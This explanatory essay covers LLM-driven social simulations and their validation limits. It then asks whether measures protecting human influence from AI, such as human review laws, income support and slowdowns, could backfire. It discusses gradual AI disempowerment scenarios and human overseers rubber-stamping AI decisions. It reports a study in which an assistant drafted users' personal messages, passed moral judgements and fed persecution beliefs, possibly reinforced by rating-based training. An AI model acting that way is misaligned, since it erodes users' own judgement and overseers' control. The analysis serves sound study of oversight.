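Forrester wrote one equation for each flow of people, so all underemployed people outside his city responded to its attractiveness in the same way. Agent-based models instead give each individual a rule. The economist Thomas Schelling built influential early ones around 1970 to study segregation. In such a model, a household might move whenever fewer than a third of its neighbours belong to its own group, and the computer calculates where everyone ends up. Because the program tracks each household, it could show what happened to a family after the city demolished its home, which Forrester's model could not.

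Critics complained that modellers chose these rules because they seemed sensible, much as Forrester had chosen his numbers. Others objected that simple rules leave out beliefs, memories and storytelling, according to *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025). In the newest simulations, a language model replaces the rules. It receives a description of a person and their situation and generates that person's actions.

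### Inside a simulated town

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes an early system of this kind, a virtual town called Smallville with 25 inhabitants. Suppose one of them is planning a Valentine's Day party. Such a system works roughly like this:

1. **Persona.** The designers write a short description of each agent, such as a sociable café owner.
2. **Memory.** The program stores what the agent sees, hears and does, and retrieves whatever seems relevant.
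3. **Prompt.** The program combines the persona, the memories and the current situation into a text, and asks the language model what this person does next.
4. **Action.** The model replies that the café owner invites a customer to the party.
5. **Shared environment.** The program carries out the action and adds the invitation to the customer's memory, so it can affect what the customer does later.
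6. **Aggregate outcome.** After many rounds, the researchers count how many agents know about the party.

In Smallville, the researchers interviewed all the agents after two simulated days. The share of the 300 possible pairs who knew each other had risen from 16.7% to 74%, and only six of the agents' 453 answers about one another were made up. So the agents can pass information to one another, but the researchers had no real town to compare with Smallville and couldn't tell whether people would have got to know each other so quickly.

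Later simulations are much larger. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* mentions one with a million agents on imitation social networks. Researchers have also used the AgentSociety platform to simulate polarisation, hurricanes and a universal basic income, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

### Agents in a system dynamics model

Language models can also make the decisions inside a more conventional simulation. *Generative agent-based modeling* (Ghaffarzadegan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with an office whose workers choose between blue and green shirts. An ordinary program represents the contact between workers, and ChatGPT makes each worker's choice. These choices influence the other workers, so a norm can spread through a reinforcing loop although nobody wrote a formula for conformity. The researchers kept the model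 simple for teaching and tested how changes to the prompt affected the results.

The same approach can produce balancing loops. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) describes a simulated epidemic in which agents quarantine themselves. If more infections make agents more cautious, their caution slows the spread.

This division of labour suits Forrester's view that people know the parts of a system but misjudge the whole. The language model supplies the parts, and the computer calculates what follows from them. The language models also don't have to do the arithmetic of stocks and delays, which many of them handled badly in the beer game.

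In a hybrid version of Forrester's city, the program could give 1,000 simulated families elsewhere a description of the city's jobs, rents and housing queues, and count how many choose to move there. If 30 choose to move before a housing programme and 45 after it starts, arrivals rise by half. The program would add the newcomers, update the jobs and vacancies, and repeat the count for the next year. The families' choices would replace Forrester's five guessed factors, but the forecast would be only as accurate as those simulated choices.

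Plausible agents can still behave unrealistically. *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (2025) describes a hybrid in which language models represented an agricultural and an environmental institution with budgets to spend. A user reported that they argued convincingly for their own interests but never made trade-offs. The policy goals were too low, so both institutions accumulated unspent money. This is a single user's report, but trade-offs over land and money are central to Forrester's results, so a city simulation would need to avoid the same fault.

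### Copies of 1,052 people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested how well a language model can stand in for particular people. An AI interviewer spoke to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. They then answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers gave the model information about each person, withheld the answers it had to predict, and compared its responses with the real ones. Participants also repeated the measures two weeks later, because people don't always agree with themselves. A revised version of the study, which used Claude Opus 5.5, gives these results:

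| Information given to the model | Survey answers correct | Correlation on personality | Average error in games (0–1 scale) | Typical exaggeration of experimental effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 | 8.2 times |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 | 5.2 times |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 | 4.9 times |
| None (the real people, two weeks later) | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 | – |

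Always guessing the most common answer gets 59.3% of the survey questions right, so knowing only someone's demographics barely helped. Using the interview and survey together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of predictions from demographics alone and the consistency of people's own answers. In the games, extra information didn't help, and the simulations did no better than guessing that everyone would make the average choice. The simulated players' choices were also closer than the real players' to the ones that earn the most money.

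The simulated answers varied too little, with 70% of the real spread when the model had only demographics and 87% when it had the interview and survey. This could distort a migration forecast because people who move to another city are often unusual. A thousand simulated families that are too alike might all stay until conditions reach some threshold, then all move at once.

The effects are exaggerated partly because the researchers measured each one relative to this narrow spread. But one experiment had no detectable effect on the real participants, and the simulations based on demographics still showed a significant one. The interview-based simulations correctly showed none. False effects would be a serious problem in policy forecasts, since the most common result in trials of social programmes is no detectable effect.

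Other tests of such "digital twins" seem to contradict each other. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered about 500 questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins built from it predicted answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the level people reach when they answer the questions again. But the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers checked. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the correlation between twins and their real counterparts averaged just 0.20, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than a model with no personal information.

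Predictions can be highly accurate yet correlate weakly with people's actual answers. If 80 out of 100 people would answer yes to a question, a twin that always answers yes is right 80% of the time, but it can't identify any of the 20 who would say no. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that a low average error on personality questionnaires doesn't prove a model has captured the individual.

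### Predicting the results of experiments

A policy forecast can get individuals wrong as long as it gets the average response right. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 could predict average responses in 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. They used it to simulate people's answers with and without each treatment and took the difference as the predicted effect. Predicted effects correlated with actual effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. In the version published in *Nature* in 2026, the correlation remained high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just repeating results it had seen.

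Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. He adds that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

Errors in the size of an effect matter greatly for Forrester's question. Suppose newcomers actually undo 30% of a housing programme's gain, an offset share of 0.3. A simulation that got the intended gain right but doubled the newcomers' response would put the share at 0.6. If it multiplied their response by five, the share would be 1.5, and a partial success would look like a backfire.

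Field experiments are closer to real policy than survey experiments are. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, but the predictions were less accurate for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics publications, so the models' training data may have included some of the results.

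Forecasts are also weaker when one condition changes the effect of another, which statisticians call an interaction. According to *The AI interviewer*, a GPT-4 replication of 154 psychology experiments reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Forrester's migration equation has many interactions because it multiplies its factors.

Researchers often check a simulation by comparing its answers with a real survey. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether simulations that do well on this check also predict the effects of interventions well. They used an experiment that tried 11 ways of influencing attitudes and behaviour on climate change with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three language models predicted individual answers almost as closely as standard regressions did, but their errors on the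 effects of the interventions were about 9 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Across countries, accuracy on answers was almost unrelated to accuracy on effects, with a correlation of 0.10.

When Li and Ji gave the models examples of how similar people had responded, their predictions of people's answers improved, but their predictions of effects got worse in eight out of nine cases. The models also overestimated how far people act on their beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's simulation of them. All three models were small and are now old, so current ones may do better, but the results suggest that adjusting a simulation until it matches opinion polls could make its forecasts worse.

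Calibrating models on experiments is more promising. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved the models' predictions for studies outside the training data.

### Plausible societies

When simulated people interact, more can go wrong, and there is less data to check the simulation against. In the preprint of their review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg examined 35 simulations with interacting agents. Fifteen were validated only by subjective judgements, such as whether the behaviour seemed believable, and some researchers used another language model to make those judgements. Most researchers ran their simulation only once, although the same prompt can produce different replies. None did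 the sensitivity analysis needed to find out which assumptions drove the results. The review covers work up to March 2025, so practice may have improved since.

Even when researchers compared simulations with real data, they often didn't test what the simulations were meant to predict. Many simulations of social media aim to predict the effects of changing a platform's algorithm, which depend on when and how users react to each other. Researchers instead checked whether the agents' posts read like real posts.

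Familiar social patterns in a simulation are weak evidence too. If agents follow the crowd, they may be responding to their situation as people would, or the language model may be reproducing descriptions of crowd behavior from scientific papers in its training data. In the million-agent simulation, agents copied earlier likes and dislikes more strongly than people do.

A reinforcing loop can turn an error like this into a very wrong forecast. Suppose 100 families leave a neighbourhood, and each departure prompts another 0.5 departures on average. The total is 100 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 200 departures. If the simulated families copy one another too readily, so that each departure prompts another 0.8, the total is 500. Balancing loops, such as scarce jobs deterring migrants, can shrink an error.

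*Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that agents may behave more and more alike as a long simulation continues, and that their use of memory deteriorates. The distortions also vary with the model. Park and colleagues saw answers narrow in Claude Opus 5.5 but found little narrowing in GPT-4o, an older model. A city that repeated its forecast after the supplier updated the model might therefore get different advice even if neither the policy nor the city had changed.

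### What remains of the old objections?

Forrester tried to predict what a city would be like after fifty years of a policy, whereas most of these experiments measured responses soon after people had read a message. Over fifty years, buildings age, firms move, and children grow up and look for work. A simulation would miss gains like those of the young children in the Moving to Opportunity experiment unless its designers included childhood.

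The designers therefore still choose the model's boundary. They can add suburbs and other cities, but someone has to decide how much land, housing and work each place has, and agents with detailed personalities don't supply that information.

Language models do more to answer the objection that Forrester guessed his numbers. Researchers can compare a simulated family's choice with a real one and fine-tune the model to correct errors. But a language model's assumptions are harder to inspect than Forrester's were. A critic could change one of his factors and rerun the model, as Jarzynka did. Nobody can find the corresponding number among a language model's billions of parameters, although a critic can change the prompt or replace the agents' choices with measured migration rates.

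An agent-based simulation can show how demolition affects tenants, newcomers and employers separately, but it can't settle the disagreement over whose gains should count most. Simulated residents could also vote on the plan, and a council might be tempted to treat the result as consent. Bickley warns against mistaking such proxies for the real population, since they have no stake in the outcome.

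Simulations can still be useful without making precise predictions. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a simulation of a campus gathering with 13,000 agents, developed with emergency planners. The planners distrusted it at first but later used it to improve volunteer training and evacuation procedures. A city could similarly test a housing form on simulated tenants to find confusing parts, then check those parts with real tenants.

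### A convincing test

A convincing test would use a policy whose results nobody knows yet, so the model can't have read them. The French job-search experiment is a good template because it also measured harm to jobseekers who got no help. Before a similar trial, researchers would fix the model version and the prompts, run the simulation many times and publish a predicted range for those who get help and those who don't. They would also publish forecasts from experts, from a small system dynamics model and from a simple rule that predicts no net effect. If the simulation beat all three across a dozen or more trials, including some of policies that failed, a council would have good reason to consult it about similar policies.

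Tests over decades are harder, but researchers can begin now. They could publish yearly forecasts of migration, rents and jobs for cities starting large housing programmes, and see how quickly the errors grow. They could also try training a language model only on text from before 1950 and simulating the effects of American public housing. A good forecast would have to include both the harm Shester found and the delay before it appeared.

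## Could measures to protect human influence from AI backfire?

Measures to protect human influence from AI could backfire, but there is little evidence that most would. More probably, people and firms would respond in ways that cancel part of the gain. For example, someone who is supposed to check an AI system's decisions might approve them without looking. Even a small chance of backfire matters, because people who lose influence may also lose the means to regain it.

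### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control to AI gradually and without any AI plotting against them, whereas many accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden takeover. People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they depend on people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions have less reason to do what people want.

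In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI replaced most workers, their wages would disappear, and firms would have less reason to make what those workers need. A firm that kept its human staff on principle would probably lose business to one that didn't.

AI could also make governments less dependent on their citizens. A state funded by oil can often ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. Governments are also limited by soldiers' ability to refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated weapons might remove that limit. Culture has a similar limit, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

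Kulveit and colleagues argue that these losses reinforce one another. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, which weakens the rules that protect workers and lets the companies earn even more. In the milder outcome, people remain well off but have little say over where society goes. In the worst outcome, people can't afford to live because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

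### A feedback model in words

Like *Urban Dynamics*, this theory is about feedback loops, but it is almost entirely verbal. Kulveit and colleagues draw a diagram of how the economy, culture and the state affect one another, without estimating the strength of any link. Those strengths determine whether an initial loss of influence levels off or keeps growing. Suppose people lose 5 points of political influence for every 10 points of economic influence they lose, and another 4 points of economic influence for every 10 points of political influence they lose. An initial economic loss of 10 points then grows to 12.5 and stops. If the two figures were 12 and 9 instead of 5 and 4, each round of losses would be larger than the last, and the losses would continue until something outside the loop stopped them.

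Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, turned the economic part of the argument into a flowchart that runs from capable AI to people who can't afford basic needs. He acknowledges that the flowchart assigns no probabilities, but it is still useful for finding places to intervene. Chin points out that intervening at the start of the chain is hard because people want capable AI, so most measures have to come later.

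Kulveit and colleagues are clearer than Forrester was about what counts as success, which for them means that institutions give people what they want. But they concede that culture shapes what people want, so a population could be content with its institutions and have almost no influence over them. A survey of satisfaction would not reveal that lack of influence.

Jedlička (2026) makes the most direct criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and treat society as passive. They leave out strikes, protest movements, early decisions that are hard to reverse, and differences between countries. For example, Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023, and the EU and China regulate AI more strictly than the United States does. He expects some countries to slide towards disempowerment while others resist,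 perhaps violently.

Jedlička is right that balancing loops are the weakest part of the theory, but he overstates the omission. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether the state could restrain the economy, or voters the state, and argue that these checks may fail. His historical example also only partly supports him. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, show that people resist, but the machines spread anyway. Jedlička says that his framework isn't a complete predictive model either, so neither side has shown whether resistance would be strong enough.

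### Requiring a human decision

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that bars employers from firing or disciplining anyone based solely on an automated system's output. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) explains that it takes effect on 1 July 2027. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system (the law doesn't define the term), a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the worker that this happened.

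National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives an example of how the law should work. Software that reads timecards flags an employee as chronically absent, but a manager checks the file and finds that the employee is on protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag. This check could fail if the manager is busy and assumes the software is right.

Suppose a company's software wrongly flags 20 workers for dismissal each year, and that a careful reviewer would catch 15 of them:

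| Situation | Wrongly flagged | Caught | Wrongly fired | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 0 | 20 | – |
| Careful review | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Hurried review | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0.67 |
| Hurried review, and the company uses the software twice as much | 40 | 10 | 30 | 1.67 |

A hurried review still saves five jobs. The law backfires only in the last row, where the review makes managers confident enough to rely on the software far more. The legal scholar Ben Green warned of this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the checking the policies require, so the policies give faulty tools undeserved legitimacy.

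There is strong evidence that people defer to software. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, about 80% of their ratings were correct, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time, and even the most experienced only 46%.

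Human review can still help. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Adding a person tended to help where people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt where the AI was better. A manager who knows why an employee was away has information the timecard software lacks, so dismissals are a promising place for human review.

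There is little direct evidence for the last row of the table. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers reported using at least one tool that automates part of management. A review requirement can't do much to spread tools that nearly all managers already use, though it could change how much managers trust them.

The wording of the law probably matters more. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), the June draft required the reviewer to investigate independently. The final law lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data the software used. If a timecard system failed to record approved leave, for instance, a reviewer who looks only at the timecards will confirm the mistake. The penalty is $500 per violation, although public prosecutors can also seek punitive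 damages. Union contracts can waive the rules if they offer certain protections instead.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, designers will have to make it possible for people to understand, override and stop these systems, and to stay aware of the temptation to rely on them too much. But reviewers also need time and skill. An employer that gives them two minutes per case could comply with much of the Act's wording while achieving very little of its purpose.

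### Reviewers who lose their skills

Human review also depends on people who could do the job themselves. A second California law, described in PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, applies the principle to medicine. It bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. If using AI weakens that judgement, the professional becomes a worse safeguard, which would be a case of shifting the burden.

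In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs that doctors lose skill after working with AI. Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights possible polyps during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

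These were experienced doctors, so the speed of the decline is worrying. But the study was not a randomised trial, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The centres also carried out many more colonoscopies after the software arrived, so tiredness or rushing might explain part of the decline.

Even if the whole fall was skill loss, the software may have done more good than harm. A 2021 analysis of five randomised trials by Cesare Hassan and colleagues found adenomas in 36.6% of examinations with such software and 25.2% without it, a gain of about 11 percentage points. If a hospital's detection rate rose 11 points in examinations with the software and fell 6 points in those without it, its overall rate would rise if it used the software in more than about 35% of examinations. The two figures come from different patients, so this is only a rough guide.

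The software probably didn't backfire as a way to find adenomas, but it may have weakened doctors' ability to judge without it. A hospital could protect both detection and doctors' judgment by having them do some examinations unaided and tracking the results.

### Income that replaces wages

If AI takes over most paid work, governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could then buy food, and their spending would still influence what firms make. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government that now depends on its citizens' taxes would instead provide the money they live on. This would weaken people's economic power over the state and increase its power over them.

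Oil-rich countries provide the closest evidence, but researchers disagree about it. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such countries might have been undemocratic even without oil. They followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for democracy to suffer as resource income grew.

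In an experiment in an Indonesian district, published in 2013, Laura Paler tested one part of this argument, the idea that taxpayers watch a government more closely. People who had been led to think about their own taxes were more willing to monitor the local budget than people who had been led to think about windfall revenue. This supports the idea, but it doesn't show how much worse governments behave when nobody pays tax.

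Alaska is a more encouraging case. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. When Governor Bill Walker roughly halved the payment in 2016, the cut became a major issue in the next election, and he abandoned his campaign. People who received money from the state could still punish a politician for reducing it. But most Alaskans also had jobs, so the dividend gave the state much less leverage over them than it would have if it had been their only income.

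People who lost their wages and received nothing would have no money to spend and little time for politics. Income support would backfire only if the state's leverage over recipients reduced their influence more than destitution would, which seems unlikely in a working democracy. It is much more plausible that this leverage would cancel part of the benefit. Governments could limit that effect by making the payment a legal right with few conditions, so that an official can't stop it to punish someone. They could also give people shares in AI companies. However, Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that owning capital isn't enough to keep power during rapid growth. His example is England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

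### Slowing down alone

A company or country that slows its own AI development gives people more time to adapt, but its competitors may then take its customers and researchers and do the work instead. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence.

Suppose a firm that does 30% of the world's frontier AI research halves its effort, which would reduce the total by 15 points. If rivals take on 10 of those points, the offset share is 0.67, and development still slows. But if the rivals are less careful, and each point of their research carries twice the risk, the firm's cut removes 15 units of risk and adds 20, so total risk rises even though development slows.

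Nobody has measured this offset for AI. Climate policy has a similar problem, called leakage, in which factories move to countries without a carbon price. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed 25 modelling studies in 2014 and found that, on average, the models estimated that increases elsewhere cancelled about 14% of the emissions that a group of countries cut. The offset could well be larger for AI, because a customer can switch to another company's AI system in an afternoon, while a steelworks takes years to move. Still, the climate estimates are a reason not to assume that rivals always cancel everything.

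Others might also copy the slowdown, which would make the offset share negative. ITPro reports that a handful of other states are working on laws like California's. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below agreed limits. A joint promise like this leaves fewer rivals to take over the work, but this one was voluntary, so any company could abandon it when a competitor pulled ahead.

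Kulveit and colleagues add that the more a restriction costs, the more people gain by evading it, so they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. A one-year slowdown can still be worthwhile if people use the year to prepare.

### AI assistants for citizens

Most people don't have time to read a planning proposal or answer a government consultation. An AI assistant could explain the proposal, ask what they think and write to the council for them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with automated institutions.

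Officials have limited attention. Suppose a council can read 100 letters a week and receives 200. If AI assistants raise the number received to 10,000, the chance that anyone reads a particular letter drops from 50% to 1%, and the public as a whole is heard no more than before. The measure would still do some good if the 100 letters the council read came from a wider range of residents, but it would backfire if the council stopped reading letters altogether.

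In a 2017 consultation, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on internet regulation, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Automated letters have since become much harder to spot. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and some by an early language model. The legislators replied to both kinds at nearly the same rate.

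An assistant may also change the opinion it is supposed to express. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that favoured one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their own views in a later survey had shifted towards it. If millions of people used the same assistant, a slight bias could move public opinion without anyone intending it.

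On the other hand, AI can help people work out what they have in common. In experiments with over 5,000 people in Britain, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) had a language model draft statements that everyone in a group divided over a political question might accept. Participants preferred its drafts to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The method produces one statement per group, which participants can criticise and revise, rather than a flood of letters.

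### More trustworthy AI

Making AI more reliable looks like the safest measure of all. But people check a reliable system less, so they may miss more of the mistakes that remain. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, and a person who checks a decision always notices a mistake:

| System | Mistakes | Share of decisions checked | Mistakes missed | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 50% | 50 | – |
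| Slightly better | 60 | 10% | 54 | 1.2 |
| Much better | 20 | 10% | 18 | 0.2 |

A modest improvement can backfire if it leads people to stop checking, while a large one is hard to undo. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found something like the first effect in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Recruiters given better AI advice about job applicants put in less effort and judged the applicants less accurately than those given worse advice. This is one experiment on one task, and Vaccaro and colleagues' review suggests that people usually do better with AI than alone.

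Even in the bottom row, people examine 100 decisions instead of 500. If the aim was to reduce mistakes, the improvement succeeded, but if the aim was to keep people involved, it made them less so. People don't mind this with a calculator, but it is more serious when the decisions concern who gets a loan or what someone should say to their partner.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant, for potential to disempower the user. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential, though the rate was much higher for topics such as relationships. In some of these, Claude wrote entire personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. In others, it made firm moral judgements about people described only by the user, or encouraged the user's belief that others were persecuting them.

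Even at a rate of one in a thousand, a service with 100 million conversations a week could have up to 100,000 such conversations. The share also rose over time. But Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for disempowerment and didn't track whether users became less able to decide for themselves.

They also found that users rated these conversations more highly than others. This could create a reinforcing loop. If a company trains its assistant to earn good ratings, the assistant may learn to take over more of people's decisions, and people may trust it more because they enjoy the result. A company that wants to protect its users' judgement therefore needs a measure of success besides their approval.

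### Early signs of failure

All five measures could look successful for years while people's influence declined. The following signs would appear earlier, but most have more than one explanation:

| Measure | Early sign | Other explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Reviewers almost never overrule the software | The software is accurate | Add test cases with known mistakes |
| Income support | The government adds conditions, or cuts payments without losing votes | A general budget crisis | See whether it also cuts spending that powerful groups want |
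| Slowing alone | Rivals gain the firm's staff and customers and raise their spending | They were growing already | Compare with their earlier plans |
| Political assistants | Officials answer a smaller share of letters | More people are writing | Ask people to explain the letters sent in their name |
| Trustworthy AI | People check fewer answers | There are fewer mistakes to find | Test how well they do without AI |

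Kulveit and colleagues also propose broader measures, such as AI's share of the economy and the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes. A new California law will provide some relevant data. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) reports that, from January 2027, employers who announce mass layoffs caused largely by automation must state which jobs and tasks they are automating, and the state will publish summaries. These won't cover companies that stop hiring, so a low count of layoffs wouldn't prove that people are keeping their place in the economy.

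### An argument against any AI rule?

Opponents of AI rules already predict that the rules will backfire. The committee's analysis of the California bill quotes a coalition of business groups, who said the bill would make it harder to develop "the very tools that can help combat bias". They could be right. A biased manager might do more harm than well-tested software, and a rule that discourages the software would then leave workers worse off.

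However, the coalition's statement doesn't fully meet the test for a backfire claim. It describes a mechanism but doesn't estimate how many useful tools the law would discourage, or how much bias they would have prevented. The committee's analysis also includes a counterexample. In 2015 Amazon abandoned software for sorting job applications because the software had learned from past hiring to exclude women. A law that discouraged a tool like that would reduce bias.

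Newsom's objection to an earlier version of the bill was more useful because it was specific. When he vetoed that version in 2025, he said it would stop employers from relying mainly on customer ratings, which can help reward good workers. Legislators dropped that restriction and passed a narrower bill. But they also weakened the human review, which shows that a law can lose much of its benefit during drafting, before anyone evades it.

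Trials of social programmes rarely find clear harm, but this is only a weak reason to expect that measures to protect human influence from AI won't backfire, because governments could easily stop those programmes. Hirschman's point that governments can correct a harmful policy depends on people having enough influence to demand a correction, and a failed measure could reduce that influence.

The same problem makes it dangerous to wait for proof. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people will permanently lose most of their influence, and a measure would cut this to 10%. If the measure has a 3% chance of causing the same loss itself, the total risk is at most 13%, so it is worth adopting unless it has other serious drawbacks. If it has a 15% chance, it would probably make things worse. Nobody knows these numbers for any of the five measures, so it makes sense to begin with those that are easy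 to reverse. California can amend its review rule next year if employers turn it into a formality. But if a government replaced its security forces with AI, hoping the AI would be reliable and obey the law better than soldiers do, there might be nobody left who could make the government change its policy.
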